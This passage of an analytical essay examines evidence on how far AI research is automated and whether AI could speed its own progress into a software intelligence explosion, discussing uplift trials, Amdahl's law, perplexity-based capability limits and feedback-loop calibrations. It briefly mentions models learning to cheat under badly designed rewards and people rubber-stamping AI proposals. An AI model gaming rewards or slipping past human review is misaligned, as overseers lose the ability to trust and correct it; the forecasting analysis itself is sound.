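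Toner and colleagues also suggest measuring how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed compared with experiments that people designed. This measure would be hard to inflate with easily produced output, because computing power is scarce and a company that gives most of it to AI's ideas must think those ideas are good.

Companies hold nearly all of this information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the most informative records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, are private, and that researchers at leading companies have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. Chan and colleagues also worry that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Outside checks would help with both problems. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and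 development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own employees.

### Whether research judgement is the last bottleneck

All these measures could rise steadily while people still did one essential task, such as setting the direction of research, an example Chan and colleagues give. If the rest of the work had to wait for people to do that task, automating it could greatly speed up progress, perhaps more than automating the first 95% of the work did, while barely changing the automation share.

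Anthropic replies, as it does about benchmarks, that most progress is incremental and that people can set the direction while AI does the rest. It also suggests that AI may lack judgement for a while and then acquire it, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

However, Anthropic's experience gives some support to the other side. Its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Someone still has to choose among them, so judgement could become a tighter bottleneck as AI does more of everything else.

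The best evidence on whether AI is acquiring this judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* divides "research taste" into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two. It uses eight new research problems, such as selecting training data. The model being tested proposes experiments and studies the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

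Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

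This makes it hard to treat research judgement as one task that AI will master last. On these problems, AI was already better than experts at choosing the next experiment but worse at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

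The problems were also tidier than most real research, because the models could check their progress against a fast, reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn removed that score from four of the problems and retested two models. The models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more, but four problems were too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

The study also bears on Anthropic's claim about incremental progress. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model examine 540 of the models' final solutions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either. Of those, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard method and 8% substantially changed one. Both people and AI could therefore make progress without inventing anything, as Anthropic would expect.

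But Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problems, and 40 hours of computing left little chance of a breakthrough as important as the transformer. Anthropic's argument is convincing about rare breakthroughs but much less so about everyday choices of what to work on. Companies make these choices constantly, and no test yet measures how well AI makes them. Forecasters should track this skill separately, because it would almost disappear in an average over all research tasks.

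### What near-full automation would look like

AI research would be almost fully automated if people could step away from it and the work would continue at about the same pace and quality. No single share can establish that, but several together could:

| Measure | Position in 2026 | Near-full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code | Claude wrote over 80% at Anthropic in May | AI writes almost all of it |
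| Independence | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, with none at level 5 | Nearly all work is at level 5 in all six of Epoch AI's stages, including "Decide" |
| Human help | People intervened in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI | People rarely need to intervene, even in projects that last months |
| Choice of projects | People set research priorities at OpenAI | AI chooses most projects and divides computing power among them |
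| Researchers' time | People set goals, direct agents and review their work | People mainly check for safety, and research doesn't wait for their ideas |

The code row is necessary but adds little, since a company could meet it while depending on people for everything else. The "Decide" stage is the most important because people still do most of the work there. Even if every row were met, progress might not be much faster, because more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

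The table omits permission lists because a company might keep requiring human approval for safety or legal reasons long after it stopped needing human ideas. A more useful measure would be how often people change AI's proposals and whether the changes help. If people approve 99 proposals out of 100, the proposals may be excellent, or people may not be reading them carefully. A company could find out which by randomly choosing some projects for AI to run for a month within fixed safety limits, then comparing the results with those of projects that people directed.

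Chan and colleagues warn that most of their measures show automation only after it has happened. Tracking the time between stages could give earlier warning. Forecasters could record when AI first leads most of the work in "Build" and "Run", then ask whether it will lead most of the work in "Decide" within a year. They would have the answer before people had left the process entirely.

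## How much faster AI research is going

AI could do most of a company's research without making that research much faster. Three quantities are easy to confuse. Uplift is the ratio of what people produce with AI help to what they produce without it, and it is easiest to measure on single tasks. A team's output is how quickly it gets useful results, and the pace of AI progress is how quickly models improve. Takeoff speed depends on the pace of progress, but most of the evidence is about uplift.

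An engineer using AI might write code ten times as fast, but her team might get results only twice as fast, because it also has to choose experiments and wait for them to run. Her company's models might then improve only one and a half times as fast, because part of their improvement comes from bigger training runs, which need more chips.

### How speed gets lost

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days, the other 20 days stay the same, and the project takes 28 days. It goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, then:

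speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

However fast the AI is, the project still needs the other 20 days, so it can never go more than 5 times faster.

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a new bottleneck. If checking AI's output added 10 days to the example above, the project would take 38 days and the speed-up would drop to 2.6.

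The formula is also useful for checking claims. A team that works four times as fast must have handed AI at least 75% of its former work, even if AI does that part instantly. If AI does that part only ten times faster, the share must be about 83%.

However, the formula assumes that people don't reorganise the rest of their work. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) considered an AI that made coding about 100 times faster but did little to help people choose experiments. They thought it would still speed up other parts of research. Chips would no longer sit idle while a team wrote code, so a company could give its best project all its computing power for a while. AI could also catch bugs before they ruined experiments and find ways to test ideas on a smaller scale. They guessed that research would go about five times faster overall.

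Computing power limits the gain even when AI speeds up everything people do. Using informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers would progress at 40% of their usual rate with a tenth of their usual computing power, and at about 22% with a thirtieth. If everyone at a company worked 30 times faster on the same chips, each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. Research would therefore go about 7 times faster rather than 30.

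### The AI R&D progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the overall effect with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks a company would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI. The comparison assumes no significant growth in computing power, and "without AI" means without any AI newer than 2024.

The multiplier covers only better methods and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, which AI researchers don't directly speed up. With a multiplier of 5 and the usual growth in compute, models would improve about three times as fast as they do now (half of 5 plus half of 1).

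The multiplier and the pace of progress can also change independently. A company could double its pace by hiring, with a multiplier of 1. It could also have a multiplier of 3 and progress no faster than before, because good ideas had become three times as hard to find. People can observe the pace, but the multiplier is much harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened without AI.

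### What the uplift studies found

The best evidence on uplift comes from randomised trials, but it is also the oldest. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects for $150 an hour. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% *longer* with AI.

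METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new estimates leaned towards a speed-up, but METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate.

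| Evidence | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, February–June 2025 | 16 developers | 19% more time with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% more) |
| METR follow-up, from August 2025 | 10 returning developers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| The same follow-up | 47 new developers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| METR survey, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times as much value; 3 times the speed |
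| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | 130 research staff | About 4 times as much output |

The survey and the poll give much higher figures than the trials. Part of the difference is probably real, since models improved quickly between early 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, which was more capable than any model in the trials. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. On average, developers in the first trial thought AI had cut their time by roughly a fifth, when it had lengthened it by about as much.

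Self-reports tend to be high partly because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on her main project. With AI she finishes the same work in 20 hours, then spends the other 20 building charts and dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 140 hours without AI, so she can honestly report working 3.5 times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as 10 hours of her main work, she has produced 1.25 times as much value as before.

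For this reason, METR (2026) asked about both speed and value. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress. Anthropic asked about output on projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the dashboards, but many respondents may have missed the distinction. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4.

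People also have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and they may guess quickly. METR examined the seven people who most often reported a gain in value of 10 times or more. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

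The survey's trend may be more reliable than its individual estimates. Asked the same question about each date, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. But METR measured a slowdown among experienced developers in early 2025, so even the 1.3 may be too high. For early 2026, an uplift factor of 1.4 to 2 seems more plausible than either the follow-up trial's uplift of a few per cent or Anthropic's factor of 4.

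### Growth in algorithmic efficiency

The pace of progress is easier to measure without relying on people's impressions, for example by how fast algorithmic efficiency grows each year. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates of this growth, some for the whole process of building a model and others only for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Time to double |
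|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (2024) | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Pretraining, small models (2025) | 1.5 times | 20.5 months |
| Pretraining, leading models (2025) | 2.5 times | 9.1 months |
| Whole process (2025) | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Whole process (2026) | 10 times | 3.6 months |

Efficiency grows by multiplication, so its pace is the number of doublings per year. Tenfold annual growth is 3.3 doublings, and 2.5-fold growth is 1.3. Even without the figure for small models, the highest estimate implies about 2.5 times the pace of the lowest. This gap is larger than the change that a doubling in pace would produce.

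Researchers usually calculate efficiency gains by estimating how much models should have improved from extra training compute alone, then crediting the rest to better methods. Any error in the compute figure therefore causes an error in the efficiency estimate, and outside estimates of compute are uncertain for models built since 2024.

A company could also appear to have better algorithms just because it bought more chips. Some methods help large models much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer with an older network design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs that used 30 times as much computing. A company that trained bigger models would gain more efficiency from an old method, and the usual calculation would count this as new algorithmic progress.

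Even a real acceleration in efficiency might not come from AI labour, because a company's algorithms would probably also improve faster if it hired faster or bought more chips for experiments. Leading companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

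Computing power for AI agents is a special case, because it provides AI labour. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that growth sped up research, that would be evidence that AI is accelerating AI research.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, so it can keep rising after models saturate any single test. A rise can come from any cause of better capabilities, including more compute.

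Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles. Training compute has grown roughly 4.5-fold a year, which would add about 10 points a year. A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would add about 7 more. On these rough figures, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would raise the yearly gain from 17 points to 24, so the index would rise only 1.4 times as fast.

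Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the uplift among Anthropic's staff really went from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point made them about 9% more productive. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower.

METR investigated the pace of AI progress at Anthropic in autumn 2026, with unusually deep access to the company. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work on AI R&D had probably caused most of the acceleration.

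This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI progress, though it implies a much smaller effect than the staff poll does. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, the pace without AI's extra help would have been 1.4 times the old one, so that help made progress about 1.4 times as fast (2 divided by 1.4).

The doubling is uncertain. Data from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old trend. Including unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely and raises one estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times. On the rough figures above, algorithmic progress would have to more than triple in speed to double the index's pace by itself, so extra computing power may have helped. This is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

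### The time horizon's doubling time

Anthropic reports that the time horizon, the length of task a model has an even chance of completing, used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives results for several leading models, from which the doubling times follow:

| Models compared | Change in time horizon | Time between releases | Doubling time |
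|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 months | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 months | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 hours | 6 months | 3 months |

METR's estimates are too uncertain to show whether progress has accelerated further since GPT-5. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time since GPT-5 could have been anything from about six weeks to eight months.

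The earlier drop, from about six months to four, is more reliable, but AI labour probably didn't cause it. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was the company's first reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. This training was a new way to improve models and a new use for computing power. In the months that followed, METR's first trial found that AI was slowing experienced developers down. AI companies' own researchers may have done better, but AI was unlikely to be helping them enough to almost double the pace.

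AI may also improve faster on tests than at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time in the company's own research. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. This suggests that benchmark doubling times are a poor estimate of how fast research is speeding up. It does not prove that models stopped improving quickly, because real projects are messier than test tasks.

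### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure of progress, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that always gave the correct next token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Companies usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

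OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are for models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects unknown new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

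On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". It proposed using perplexity and other tests to set shared limits on capability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

OpenAI's pretraining loss had started falling much faster, which is relevant to takeoff speed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

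The sevenfold figure is weaker evidence of a takeoff than it sounds, because it compares a burst of progress with a long period that was mostly flat. OpenAI had made little progress in pretraining for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Most of the earlier fall happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI attributes the recent burst mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

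The measurements may also contain errors. OpenAI tested its models on a small set of its own code kept out of training, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the models may have improved more during the flat period than the curve shows.

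Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, but he said a limit based on it would have three drawbacks, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss, companies could game the measure, and a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat.

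Kaplan supported the first objection with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 points with almost identical losses.

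Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall (52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that this figure necessarily applies to the leading companies. Comparing perplexity across companies is also difficult because they use different data and tokens. Microsoft's AI chief made a similar complaint, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

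Kaplan's objections to using perplexity as a limit are convincing, but they matter less for detecting acceleration. A company can track its own loss over time using the same text and tokens. It could then detect a surge in pretraining research, which Pachocki thinks AI could cause "as soon as 2027". But a bigger training run also lowers loss, so the figures are hard to interpret unless the company publishes how much compute it used. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and exact totals for each model would be even more useful.

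### Which reading would be the strongest sign

The same rise in capability can have very different causes. Suppose a company's models normally gain 17 points a year on the Epoch index, and one year they gain 24. The table uses the rough figures above and assumes that efficiency keeps pace with the research budget, as it roughly has in the past. The budget covers staff and computing power for experiments, but not computing power for AI agents.

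| Possible cause | Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in research budget | Index gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a normal year) | 4.5 times | 3 times | 3 times | 17 points |
| Bigger training runs | 13.5 times | 3 times | 3 times | 24 points |
| More people and experiments | 4.5 times | 9 times | 9 times | 24 points |
| AI labour | 4.5 times | 9 times | 3 times | 24 points |

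The strongest sign would be algorithmic efficiency growing much faster while the research budget grows no faster than before. To measure efficiency, a company could train pairs of models at several sizes, one with last year's methods and one with this year's, using the same computing power for both so that bigger training runs aren't mistaken for better algorithms. It should compare the finished models, so that the result includes gains from reinforcement learning, and use tests that outsiders keep private, so that the result is harder to game.

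The company would still need to show that AI caused the acceleration, because its researchers might have had a lucky year. METR has suggested taking AI away from randomly chosen workers for a month to measure how much they value it. A company could do the same with whole research teams and compare their results with those of teams that kept AI, which would give a rough estimate of the progress multiplier. A month is short for research, and few companies would want to slow down their best teams, but even a small trial would be better evidence than another staff poll.

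The size of the acceleration matters too. A doubling of the pace of research, like the one METR reported at Anthropic, is only modest evidence for a fast takeoff, because people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect AI to speed up research somewhat. If a doubling had a 90% chance of happening in a fast takeoff and a 60% chance in a gradual one, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and observing a doubling would raise a 30% belief in a fast takeoff to 39%.

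Research going five times as fast would be far more informative, because efficiency would triple about every ten weeks instead of every year. If this continued through two generations of models while the research budget grew no faster than before, it would be hard to reconcile with a gradual takeoff, even if no one yet knew whether the gains could sustain themselves.

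## When gains in AI produce further gains by themselves

AI could make research five times as fast without speeding it up any further. Each improvement makes AI better at research, so more research gets done, but it also uses up an easy idea, so the next improvement takes more research. Progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect outweighs the second.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If a doubling makes AI good enough to double a company's research output, the next doubling takes just as long, and progress is fast but steady. If output triples, the next doubling takes two-thirds as long, and progress accelerates with the same people and chips. If output rises only 1.5 times, the next doubling takes a third longer, and progress slows.

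### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues express this as a formula made of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

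The return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If both triple every year, the return is 1. If efficiency only doubles while effort triples, the return is about 0.63. The return falls when good ideas become scarcer. Research effort includes people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI agents, each weighted by its share of spending.

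The second factor is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve and training compute stays the same. The factors multiply because each gain passes through all three. Better algorithms make better models, which do more research, which finds better algorithms. One weak factor can therefore stop the acceleration even if the other two are strong.

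### The first calibration

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into the formula. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is 1. For the third factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and get about 6.5, equivalent to the 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute used earlier. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

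Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The uplift probably averaged less than 15% per point on the index. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift alongside a 16-point rise, which is about 9% per point. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold uplift. At 9% per point, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points and raises research effort about 1.5 times, but the next doubling needs twice the effort. If the true uplift was only twofold, the figure is about 4% per point.

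The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. The table gives the threshold for the range of published growth estimates, assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
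| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest growth estimate, a 9% response would be enough for gains in AI to produce further gains by themselves. But that estimate dates from 2026, when companies were rapidly giving AI agents more computing power. Research effort was probably growing faster than threefold by then, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

The 9% could also be too high or too low. Even an accurate figure for staff uplift would overstate the gain in research effort, because labour is only one input to research. But the 9% is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the first eight points made Anthropic's staff 1.2 times as productive and the last eight made them another 3.3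 times as productive, the total would still be fourfold, but the recent response would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold.

Another way to estimate the response is to use a company's accounts. According to older studies cited by Cunningham and colleagues, one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the model. More copies help research only in proportion to their share of R&D spending. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend about half its R&D budget on running AI researchers to meet the condition, and at 15%, even the whole budget would not be enough. No company publishes the share it spends on running AI researchers.

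Two of the economists behind the model, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They are least certain about how algorithmic progress responds to better AI models, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A second calibration, close to the threshold

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to adding all research effort into one total, because that implies enough first-year students could replace a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli instead asks how many research tasks AI can do at all (capability) and how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power (efficiency).

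AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but overall progress is still limited by the tasks that only people can do. Greater capability alone lets AI take on more tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips over them and gets little extra work done.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. If research work has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. That gives a capability return of 3.45, well above the required 1. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of only 1.07.

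To allow for errors in these inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. The ranges are rough judgements, so this figure shouldn't be read as a 49% chance of an explosion. The growth rate of efficiency mattered more than all the other inputs together. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

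Tadepalli estimates whether the feedback would eventually become strong enough for an explosion if recent trends continued, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether it is strong enough already. Tadepalli's result is therefore not directly comparable with the 9% figure, though it looks more favourable to an explosion. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which is the main point of dispute.

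### The case for an explosion on fixed chips

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that AI has fully automated AI research and that the supply of chips then stops growing. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. Because AI now does the research, better software means more research, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

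If *r* is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Eth and Davidson call this a "fizzle", but AI would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. They consider that comparable to the recent pace of improvement from software and chips combined.

Central estimates of *r* from past research are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. After allowing for gains that these figures miss, Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* for AI software was between 1 and 4, then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would no longer be growing. They put the chance of a software explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

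Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add the extra capability that more efficient training allows | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Subtract for no growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
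| Subtract for no larger machines to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Subtract for ideas running out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

They put the plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6. The final estimate of 1.2 depends heavily on the second row, which doubles the estimate based on small experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the final estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down.

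Davidson and Houlden also guessed that full automation would at first make software progress about eight times as fast, and that software could then improve between a million and 10 quadrillion times before reaching its limits. On these guesses, there is about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. Roughly three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Progress at this rate would be a fast takeoff by most definitions, but much slower than the takeoff over weeks or hours that Yudkowsky described.

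### The case that computing power would stop it

Automated researchers would have to share a fixed supply of chips for their experiments. Whether this stops the acceleration depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well careful thought can replace experiments, using the elasticity of substitution between the two. If the elasticity is above 1, thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. Fully automated researchers would then cause an explosion only if progress could also explode with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

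One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which means that computing and researchers can replace each other quite easily.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity falls to about zero, which means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

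The data cannot show which assumption is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. It would not matter if the true ratio were a different constant, but the result could be badly distorted if the ratio changed over the years.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether experiments must grow along with the models. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. It could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also stop each experiment once the answer is clear.

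Whitfill and Wu's second version provides a reply to the first of these points. Better algorithms also make the leading models cheaper to train, and if companies respond by making those models more powerful, they can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. This holds even if researchers can learn from runs a thousandth of the size, as long as that fraction stays the same. To run more experiments, they would have to keep reducing the fraction, learning as much from runs a ten-thousandth of the size, then a hundred-thousandth. Companies could measure whether AI is helping them do that.

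A shortage of chips might also make algorithms less useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without the main inventions of those years. Together, the inventions they tested improved efficiency by a factor of less than 10, and adding published estimates for those they hadn't tested still gave a factor of less than 100.

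Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer and a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data, both of which help more as training runs get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, these two changes accounted for 88% of it. With a very small computing budget, the gain over the same years might have been only about 20-fold.

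If future inventions follow this pattern, a company whose supply of chips stopped growing would soon see its algorithms improve more slowly too. But the evidence comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and is extrapolated to far larger training runs. It also stops in 2023, before companies trained models to reason. And Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have invented algorithms for large runs because they expected more chips. AI working with a fixed supply could look for algorithms that suit smaller runs.

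Davidson and Houlden allowed for this problem when they cut *r* from 3 to 1.7, but they may not have cut it enough. A slightly larger cut would put their final estimate below 1. Limited computing power is therefore still a good reason to doubt that AI could sustain an explosion through software alone, though it doesn't prove this impossible.

Training time is a weaker objection. New models can take months to train, but a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten each run. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. Training time would delay an explosion and leave smaller gains for improving the models, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the explosion.

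Companies can also use income from better AI to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a larger version of their model, where it can drive acceleration even if software alone can't. But chips and data centres take time to build, so this feedback is slower and should be easier for outsiders to see.

### Gains that run out

Even if the condition holds today, it may not hold next year. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others, which could cause a temporary spurt of progress.

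Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI can only speed up the second. Each month AI makes that process twice as fast:

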